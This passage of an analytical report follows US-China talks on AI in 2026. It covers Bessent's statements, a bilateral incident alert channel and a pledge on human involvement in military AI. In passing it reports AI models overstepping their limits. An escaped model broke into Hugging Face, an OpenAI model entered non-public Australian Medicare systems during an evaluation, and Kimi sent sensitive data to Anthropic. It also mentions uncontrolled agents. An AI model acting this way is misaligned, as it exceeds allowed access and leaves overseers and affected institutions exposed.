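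The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May also leaves out AI. It covers trade and investment, describes the two boards as the "cornerstone" of the agreement, and is detailed enough to name yttrium and scandium among the minerals in short supply. Two days later Bessent told Reuters that the summit's most important achievements were the protocols on trade, investment and AI, according to News Times' *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce* (2026).

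The boards could not easily take on AI either. The Board of Trade would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", which, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, leaves AI and advanced chips "outside the room". The AI dialogue would need a separate forum, and the two governments had not announced one. By contrast, after the 2023 Woodside summit, the White House's readout and China's state news agency had both reported the agreement to hold AI talks.

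### Beijing's confirmation

On 19 May China's state broadcaster, CCTV, asked the foreign ministry about reports that the two sides had agreed to talk about AI. Guo now replied that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*. A ministry can use a state broadcaster's question to announce something it has already decided to say, but there is no way to tell from the transcript whether that happened here.

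The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) described Guo as confirming Bessent's earlier remarks. He confirmed the most important part, that there would be a dialogue, but gave no date and did not say what it would cover. He also did not support MLex's report of 15 May that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails, which would be a much later step than agreeing to talk.

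Guo didn't mention non-state actors, but Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had done so on 12 May, citing the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to such groups, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and, much like Bessent, preferred narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlapped.

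But her list of subjects was longer than his and included joint exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents, because one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons and to discuss terrorist misuse, loss of control over AI agents, and jobs. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Together, their remarks suggest that Beijing would have listened to a broader proposal than the one Bessent described, although none of them was setting out an agreed Chinese agenda.

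### China's answer to the claim of an American lead

The foreign ministry did not reply to Bessent's claim in any of the briefings where it discussed AI. On 19 May, Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers" without saying whether the United States was ahead.

The closest thing to a reply came at the ministry's regular press conference on 5 June. CCTV said that some Western media saw AI as a contest between China and the United States, and asked for China's view. Spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that AI was not the property of the major powers, and that "contest and rivalry" should certainly not dominate it. Because she rejected the idea of a race, she did not have to discuss who was winning. She didn't name Bessent, and the question was about the media, so there is little basis for calling this an answer to him.

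Mao's position fits a little awkwardly with Guo's, since calling a country a leading AI power already compares it with others. The two positions are consistent if Beijing wants to be recognized as a leading power but objects to Washington treating AI as a competition.

By late June Bessent was calling a Chinese lead the biggest risk in AI. China made its next major statement on AI on 20 July, when spokesman Lin Jian summarised the results of the World AI Conference in Shanghai at the ministry's regular press conference. Twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, and around 80 countries and international organisations had joined a high-level meeting on governance. The statement again left out the United States, and Lin did not mention the dialogue with Washington. A report that the dialogue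 would begin in September came out the next day.

The table compares Bessent's statements with the official accounts.

| Statement | AI dialogue | Protocol | Non-state actors | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent to CNBC, 14 May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese foreign ministry, readout, 14 May | No | No | No | No |
| Trump on Air Force One, 15 May | Only "working together" | No | No | Yes |
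| Chinese foreign ministry, briefing, 15 May | No | No | No | No |
| Wang Yi, 15 May | No | No | No | No |
| White House, fact sheet, 17 May | No | No | No | No |
| Chinese foreign ministry, briefing, 19 May | Yes | No | No | No; "two leading AI powers" |
| Chinese foreign ministry, briefing, 5 June | No | No | No | No; objects to "contest and rivalry" |
| Chinese foreign ministry, briefing, 20 July | No | No | No | No |

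The claims about the protocol and the focus on non-state actors therefore rest on Bessent's word. His account carries considerable weight because he attended the summit and was expected to lead the American side in the AI talks, and officials often agree on more than they publish. But neither government's published accounts showed whether China had accepted the purpose he gave for the talks.

### The missing timetable

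The New York Times noted after the May interview that Bessent had given no date for the talks. On 19 May, on the sidelines of a G7 finance ministers' meeting in Paris, he told Reuters that officials would probably start consulting each other on AI guardrails in four to eight weeks, or between 16 June and 14 July. Beijing never confirmed this, and by 21 July Reuters was reporting that the talks would take place in September.

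Even a meeting on 1 September would have come 15 weeks after the Paris interview, almost twice Bessent's upper limit. He may have meant quieter preparatory contacts, since "consult" is a looser word than "negotiate". If such contacts took place on his timetable, neither government announced them.

The Paris interview helped clarify whether "these models" in the May interview included open-weight ones. Reuters reported that the effort was meant to keep powerful models such as Mythos, "or tools from China's DeepSeek", from non-state actors. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so its inclusion suggests that Bessent wanted the talks to cover Chinese open models as well as closed American ones. However, this wording is the reporter's paraphrase, and Reuters did not explain how anyone would keep a freely downloadable model from criminals.

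### Voluntary cooperation after June

Bessent had also told CNBC that everything the AI companies did with the government was voluntary. He held to this position in late May, when reporters asked whether the government needed further measures to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reported that he called the companies "excellent partners" and said the administration would find a solution for "the maximum calculus".

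An executive order in June followed the same approach on paper. It called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's article that October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A company could in principle decline to take part and still release its model.

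Anthropic had no such choice about the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June. The company's two most advanced models did not return until 1 July, and Mythos 5 was still restricted after that. The order was aimed at foreign access, but Anthropic took Fable 5 away from Americans too, probably because a company that sells access over the internet can't easily tell which of its customers are foreign.

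Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The argument is convincing as an account of companies' incentives, because after 12 June any developer deciding whether to show officials a new model early knew that the government could force a model off the market. Some might have cooperated anyway, for better testing or good relations, but it became harder to tell whether a developer was cooperating willingly or out of caution.

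Bessent's defenders could reply that the withdrawal was short and affected one company, and that the order still imposed no general duty. Reuters reported in July that the administration was negotiating voluntary safety standards with AI companies and had not announced any regulatory measures. "Voluntary" was therefore still a fair description of the official policy, though not of what had happened to Anthropic.

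The June withdrawal also fit Bessent's stated aim poorly. Export controls restrict access by nationality, so a hospital in Canada could lose a model while a criminal in Ohio kept it. The controls also belonged to Commerce, and Bessent had deferred to that department in May when Kernen asked him about chips. China's negotiators would have good reason to ask who in Washington decided whether a frontier model could be released, and whether Bessent could speak for Commerce.

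### The July report of talks in September

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two countries would hold their AI talks in September, probably before Xi's planned visit to the United States on the 24th. The story, which AsiaOne carried as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), relied on five unnamed people. Four of them said Bessent would lead the American side, though Quartz (2026) attributed this to all five. The talks would be the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

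Three of the sources said that the agenda, the location and the other participants were still under discussion and that preparations were at an early stage. The White House, the State Department, the Treasury and the Chinese ministries that Reuters contacted did not immediately respond. Beijing had said nothing in public about the dialogue since confirming it in May.

Bessent did not directly confirm the report when he appeared on Fox Business the same day. He said the government was "finding watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models, and called this unacceptable. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that can reveal where the text came from. A Chinese model that reproduces an American model's watermark may have been distilled from it. Bessent promised to look into this in the coming days or weeks.

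Bessent had changed the subject to copying, much as American officials accused the Chinese of changing the subject in Geneva. Copying does affect the spread of powerful models, but Bessent presented it as an intellectual property issue and had Chinese companies in mind. Washington had also delayed adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

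China's priorities for the talks overlapped with Bessent's but focused on American models and policy. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. One source said China wanted technical discussions, not political ones. This was a surprising request to make of a delegation led by a finance minister, though the Americans said they had wanted the same in Geneva.

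Triolo expected little from a first meeting. He thought the two sides might try to settle some basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". That definition matters because any later rule would depend on it, and a definition based on the computing power used in training would cover different models from one based on hacking ability. One of the sources said officials in Beijing would deliberate for another month before deciding which ministries to send.

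## From September to early December 2026: the talks begin and what Bessent said of them

By September the American side had a rough agenda for the AI dialogue. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the United States intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agentic systems, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The United States also wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Bessent had described a similar worry about misuse to CNBC in May, but he had not mentioned any contact between American and Chinese companies then.

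### Bessent's offer before the talks

*Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress on 15 September that Chinese firms were distilling closed American models, and that the United States should respond with more open-source models of its own. This makes commercial sense, because foreign developers who want downloadable weights have many good Chinese models to choose from, and American ones would win back some of those users. But criminals can download American weights as easily as Chinese ones, so the policy conflicts with his aim in May of keeping powerful models from non-state actors.

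The next day he sent a short statement to Axios. It began, "The United States remains the leader in AI", and said that Washington was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models".

Bessent again put the American lead first, but this time he did not say it was the reason the talks could happen. "Shared risks" was also broader than the aim he gave in May, since it could include a model that escapes its developer's control, where there is no criminal to keep out. His phrase "these models" in the May interview had left unclear whether open-weight models were part of the subject. He now said explicitly that they were, though discussing them is still far from agreeing to restrict them.

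"Bifurcation" was new, and Bessent didn't define it. It usually means a world split between American and Chinese technologies that don't work together. If he meant that, the concern is largely commercial, and American chip controls contribute to the split. He may instead have meant that two countries with separate safety tests and vocabularies would struggle to understand each other in a crisis. His later remarks about misunderstandings fit the second reading better.

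Neither government wanted to slow AI down. Axios reported that the Trump administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to do so. That same week, China's foreign ministry pushed back against similar calls from American companies, warned against "fear-mongering", and repeated the line about "open and inclusive development" that Guo Jiakun had given a Japanese broadcaster in May. The negotiators therefore had some room to discuss warnings and tests, but very little to discuss limits.

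A senior administration official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Greer were "the point guys on China". That supports the view that he got the job through the trade talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina earlier that month, so Bessent was not in charge of AI diplomacy in general.

### The first dialogue, in New York

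Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and Li Chenggang on Sunday 20 September at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in Manhattan. Almost 18 weeks earlier, Bessent had predicted consultations within four to eight weeks. The bank took no part in the talks and had lent the space because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of the area, according to Stanciuc. Working-level teams continued the talks into Monday.

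He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent the American one, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). He was already Bessent's counterpart, though there had been months of speculation about whom Beijing would send. Cai Qi, who had been rumoured for the role, did not fill it in New York. He Lifeng and Li are economic officials, and if either government brought AI specialists, the public accounts do not name them.

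Those accounts do not mention Liao Min either, although he had been with He Lifeng in Incheon in May. The public record does not show whether he attended. News reports of such meetings often name only the most senior people, so he could have been there or joined the working-level teams without being mentioned.

Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026). He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and he thought it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between what he called the No. 1 and No. 2 AI powers. Stanciuc describes him as presenting a way to communicate rather than anything close to a treaty.

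The best-practices protocol of May was meant to prevent harm by keeping models away from criminals. The proposed incident alert channel would be used after something had gone wrong, to limit the damage or stop the other government from misreading what happened. It could also cover accidents, which the May aim left out. It would require much less of companies, since nobody would have to delay a release or turn away a customer to send a warning.

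Greer said the talks left out export controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them, which were China's main complaint in Geneva in 2024. If his account is complete, Chinese officials were willing to discuss AI in New York without discussing chips in return. That counts against the theory that China came mainly for concessions on chips, though it may have attended this first meeting hoping to raise the subject at a later one.

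The Chinese side said very little. Li told reporters the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua mentioned AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade and did not mention the American proposal. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism was an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy. His description was premature, because Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the mechanism.

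On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two governments had already talked about AI for a day in Geneva in 2024, but not as part of the trade talks. The ministry counted the New York meeting as the eighth round of those talks.

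The ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said the two sides had reached "multiple points of consensus" on economic and trade issues such as tariff cuts and the new trade and investment councils. In a separate sentence about AI, he said only that the dialogue had taken place, not that China had agreed to anything.

The Americans described the same day a little differently. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, reported that the two sides discussed setting up a formal dialogue on AI, which suggests that the Americans did not think they were already holding one. The difference may only be one of labels, but it affects the count, because the dialogue had begun by the time the presidents met on the Chinese account but not on the American one.

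Bessent also said the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". This slightly supports the news agencies' account of the May summit, in which the delegations were already discussing guardrails. But he was talking about trade as well as AI, and the phrase would fit even if the officials were only resuming work on the Board of Trade.

### The White House summit

Xi met Trump at the White House on Thursday 24 September, during a three-day visit. On Saturday the two governments said they had agreed to establish a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing had publicly accepted the American idea within a week of hearing it in New York, though it had never done so with the protocol Bessent announced in May.

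CBS News reported that the summit "produced no major breakthroughs", although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The News International's *US, China agree to $30 billion tariff cuts* (2026) described an eight-point consensus that included the tariff deal and a formal AI dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and another exchange would follow in November.

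China's foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the two leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". If Xi did agree to the new term, his foreign ministry didn't use it in its name for the talks.

This could cause practical problems. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, while the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An official who read an agreement on "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense would think it covered almost nothing that existed in 2026. Triolo had suggested in July that a first meeting might at least settle what counts as a frontier model, but the September announcements renamed the technology without defining that category.

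According to The Straits Times, Trump agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In May he had told reporters that he and Xi were "possibly working together for guardrails". The two positions are easier to reconcile if he did not consider the channel a guardrail. It does not limit what a company may build, so he could approve it and still refuse anything that might slow American developers. The channel therefore met the condition about innovation that Bessent had set out in May, which probably explains why it succeeded when broader ideas did not.

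### Bessent in October

In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent told *The Axios Show* that the New York talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. This is odd, because both governments had announced the agreement a week earlier. He may have recorded the interview before the announcement, or he may have meant a detailed proposal for how the agreed channel would work, but in either case the details were still open.

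As in May, Bessent warned of non-state actors, but he now added uncontrolled agents. His view of where the danger came from had changed more. In May he had named Mythos and the next models from OpenAI and Google. Now he was worried about Chinese open-source models, which he called "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, "without guardrails", and available anywhere in the world. He did not say how he had arrived at the percentages.

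Bessent thought the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He said one thing that had changed their minds was an incident in which Kimi, Moonshot AI's model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He had just spent time with the Chinese delegation and may have heard something like this from them. But the account is his, and it helps his case because it suggests Beijing is coming round to the American view of open models. Brown also reports that China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel information and "cognitive" warfare against the government. That worry is about the Communist Party's control over what people read, which is a different problem from a gang breaking into a bank.

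On domestic policy, Bessent had moved some way from his earlier statement that "everything has been voluntary". He said that reviews of new models were still voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. This was more accurate, since the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. His slogan was now "safe acceleration". As with "highest performance calculus" in May, he named two desirable goals without saying which would take priority if they conflicted.

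When the interviewer asked about executives who warned that they might lose control of their models, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He was putting the responsibility on the companies, so the reply was less of a break with his earlier position than it sounds. He told Axios that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility, and he did not offer to make them slow down or to ask China for the same. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, which is why several executives wanted the governments involved. He also said the country should "start worrying more about resilience and defense", beyond the race to the frontier. That is closer to the Treasury's work with banks since April than to his warnings about losing to China.

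### The speech of 10 November

Bessent set out the American plans most fully on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Trump and Xi were to meet again the following week at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In prepared remarks quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

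In the speech, Bessent distinguished what China had accepted from what it had not. He said the two sides had agreed on the channel, but described the exchanges on testing and human judgment as things "we also expect". EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those exchanges. In May he had made no such distinction when he spoke of a protocol the countries were "going to set up", so the later speech was more modest and, on the public record, more accurate.

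In the May interview, the purpose of "best practices" was to keep models out of the hands of non-state actors, but in November it was to check models before release. The two purposes can overlap, because a test that finds a dangerous hacking ability gives the developer a reason to restrict access. But tests can also look for problems that needn't involve a criminal, such as a model deceiving its users or ignoring instructions. The Straits Times' account of the November speech does not mention non-state actors.

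The "misunderstanding between our two systems" could refer to political systems, with officials in one capital misjudging the other's intentions, or to AI systems that interact in ways neither government planned. Bessent may not have had a sharp distinction in mind, and an alert channel would help with both problems. He raised neither in the May interview, although Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had raised the first that same week.

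Bessent made no commitment to limit how fast AI advances, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. He said the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and would have to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". The press accounts of the speech do not include his claim that China was talking because the United States led. The claim would have been awkward that evening, since China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same gala. Xie said cooperation might not resolve every challenge but "none can be resolved without it".

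Two days earlier, CBS had released an interview in which Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails". He added that he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. He was wrong about the restrictions, since China already required companies to register and test models. The mistake matters for the talks because a president who thinks China has no rules will see any American rule as a one-sided sacrifice.

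### How an alert would have to work

Nobody has published a procedure for the incident alert channel, but the necessary steps are fairly easy to work out from an incident like the accidental break-in at Hugging Face in July. Suppose the next escaped model breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai.

1. Someone notices. This will usually be the developer, which sees strange activity in its own records, or the hospital, which sees an intruder.
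2. The developer tells its own government what happened and whether the model is still running.
3. Officials in Washington decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China.
4. A designated office sends the warning to a designated office in Beijing, which must be able to confirm that the message is genuine.
5. Chinese officials compare the warning with what their own defenders can see, and pass it to the hospital.
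6. The developer shuts the model down, the hospital closes the hole, and each government tells the other when its part is finished.

According to EconoTimes, officials have not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. These questions cover most of the decisions officials would have to make under pressure.

The published descriptions of the threshold differ slightly. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. In November, according to EconoTimes, he spoke of a serious incident involving a government's "SI models". The first description depends on how much harm an incident might do, and the second also depends on whose model caused it. The hospital break-in would probably meet both, while an incident in which a model only copied some public web pages without permission would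 meet neither.

The cases in between are harder to judge. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached the records of individual patients or clients. A government that discovered such an intrusion before anyone explained it might well consider it a national security incident. But if every such case triggered an alert, officials would soon have to sort through many minor reports, each revealing something about how the sending country's companies test their models.

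The two governments may also disagree about what kind of harm counts. The spy chief who warned of cognitive warfare could see a flood of AI-written rumours about the Chinese leadership as an attack on national security, while many Americans would call it speech. Unless the threshold addresses such cases, Beijing might expect alerts that Washington would never think to send.

The slowest step in a warning may come before the governments talk to each other. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reported that the Australian government did not hear of the June incident until September. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened that delay. Prompt warnings would require developers to report serious incidents quickly to their own governments, but the public descriptions of the channel cover only what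 governments tell each other.

The contact matters because of speed and trust. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an office must be able to answer alerts at any hour, in a language both sides can use. Bessent leads the dialogue, but running a round-the-clock watch is different work, and the American agencies with the relevant expertise were already competing over frontier AI. On the Chinese side, the dialogue has so far belonged to a trade mechanism, which would be poorly suited to receiving overnight reports of a rogue model.

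Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, according to EconoTimes. He argues that the United States and China still lack common criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Cold War comparison is limited because a government knows when it has launched a missile but may not know what a private company's AI model has done.

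The response to a warning is the least developed part. The government receiving it could be expected to hold off on retaliating while it checks the facts. But if Chinese officials thought Washington was using "accident" as a cover for spying, they would want evidence, such as the model's activity records, which American officials would hesitate to hand over. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hold back even these. A few exchanges about minor faults would let each side learn whether the other's reports are reliable.

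A government's incentive to use the channel would also vary by incident. Washington gains most from sending a warning when Beijing would otherwise find the intruder and assume the worst, and least when the hospital would never have noticed, even though the hospital then needs the warning most. An agreement that let the sender decide whether to warn would therefore work better for preventing a crisis between the two governments than for protecting the victims of an incident.

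The channel fits Bessent's original aim only loosely. Suppose a criminal gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American bank. If each government reports incidents involving its own country's models, China should send the alert. But the developer cannot see what the gang is doing, so Beijing has nothing to report, and the bank and the American government know first. The Kimi leak was similar, since the data arrived at an American company. To be useful against non-state actors, the channel would have to carry warnings about anyone's model from whoever has the information.

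### Shenzhen and the military agreement

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. At APEC that day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He said SI could do a lot of good but also had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control.

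In May Bessent had talked about applying American best practices and values to AI and rolling them out "to the world". That goal is compatible with Trump's speech if Trump was objecting to rules that other countries write. Axios reported that at a G7 press conference in June, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had discussed a US-led effort to coordinate AI standards worldwide, with Bessent standing among the cabinet members. But a government that rejects global regulation on principle will find it harder to persuade others to adopt its own standards, and China was offering a rival forum for writing them.

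The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne. He had not mentioned military AI in May.

Bessent's wording leaves it unclear which military decisions he thinks humans should be involved in. He first said "any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence said SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke of launching any "major military operation". "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to follow, but "major" might exclude that and much hacking. He did not say who decides what is major.

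The new understanding's word "involved" is also weak. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by a machine is involved in the decision, even if the officer cannot judge the list. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons used the stronger word "control", but it applied to a much narrower set of decisions.

Checking compliance would be very hard, because a missile looks the same from the outside whether a person or a program gave the order, and armies do not show their rivals how they make decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. AsiaOne reports that Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards" but did not name any. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes Xi's appeal for human control and Trump's call for cooperation on SI. According to EconoTimes, it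 does not describe a specific safety mechanism that the two leaders had agreed on. As with the protocol in May, the public details came mainly from Bessent.

He insisted that competition between the countries would not affect the military agreement. He has a point, because neither government wants a program to start a war on its own, and each therefore has a reason to keep the rule whatever the other does. But in combat, if one side's machines can find and hit a target in seconds, a commander on the other side who waits for human approval may lose the target or the weapon. This competitive pressure to skip approval is strongest in the fast-moving situations where a mistake would be most dangerous.

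### The interview of 20 November

In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" models that Chinese companies had released and attackers were already using. His account of the lead had changed considerably since May, when he said it made talks with China possible. The two claims are compatible, but only the earlier one gives China's government a role in solving the problem.

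The claim about defence is partly right. A better model can help defenders find flaws first, as Mythos did in the spring, but only if they have access to it and then fix what it finds. An old model is good enough to break into a small business that has not updated its software for a year, no matter how far ahead the best American laboratory is. Bessent's own call in October for more attention to resilience addresses that problem better than a longer lead would.

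Calling the models dangerous also made an agreement on them more necessary and harder to reach. In September, Bessent expected the talks to cover open-weight models, and in October he thought Beijing was beginning to see the risk. By November, he told an American audience to rely on staying ahead. He reported no progress with China on open weights, and the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions earlier that week.

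The foreign ministry had said the AI dialogue would continue in November. On the eve of the APEC summit, the two governments had still not announced a separate date for it. Reports from Shenzhen cover the leaders' remarks but do not mention a working session on AI, though officials may have held one in private.

As of 5 December, Trump and Xi had yet to hold their fourth meeting of the year, which they expected to have at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists two pieces of unfinished business for the meeting, both about trade: the final tariff cuts under the Board of Trade and the future of the tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".
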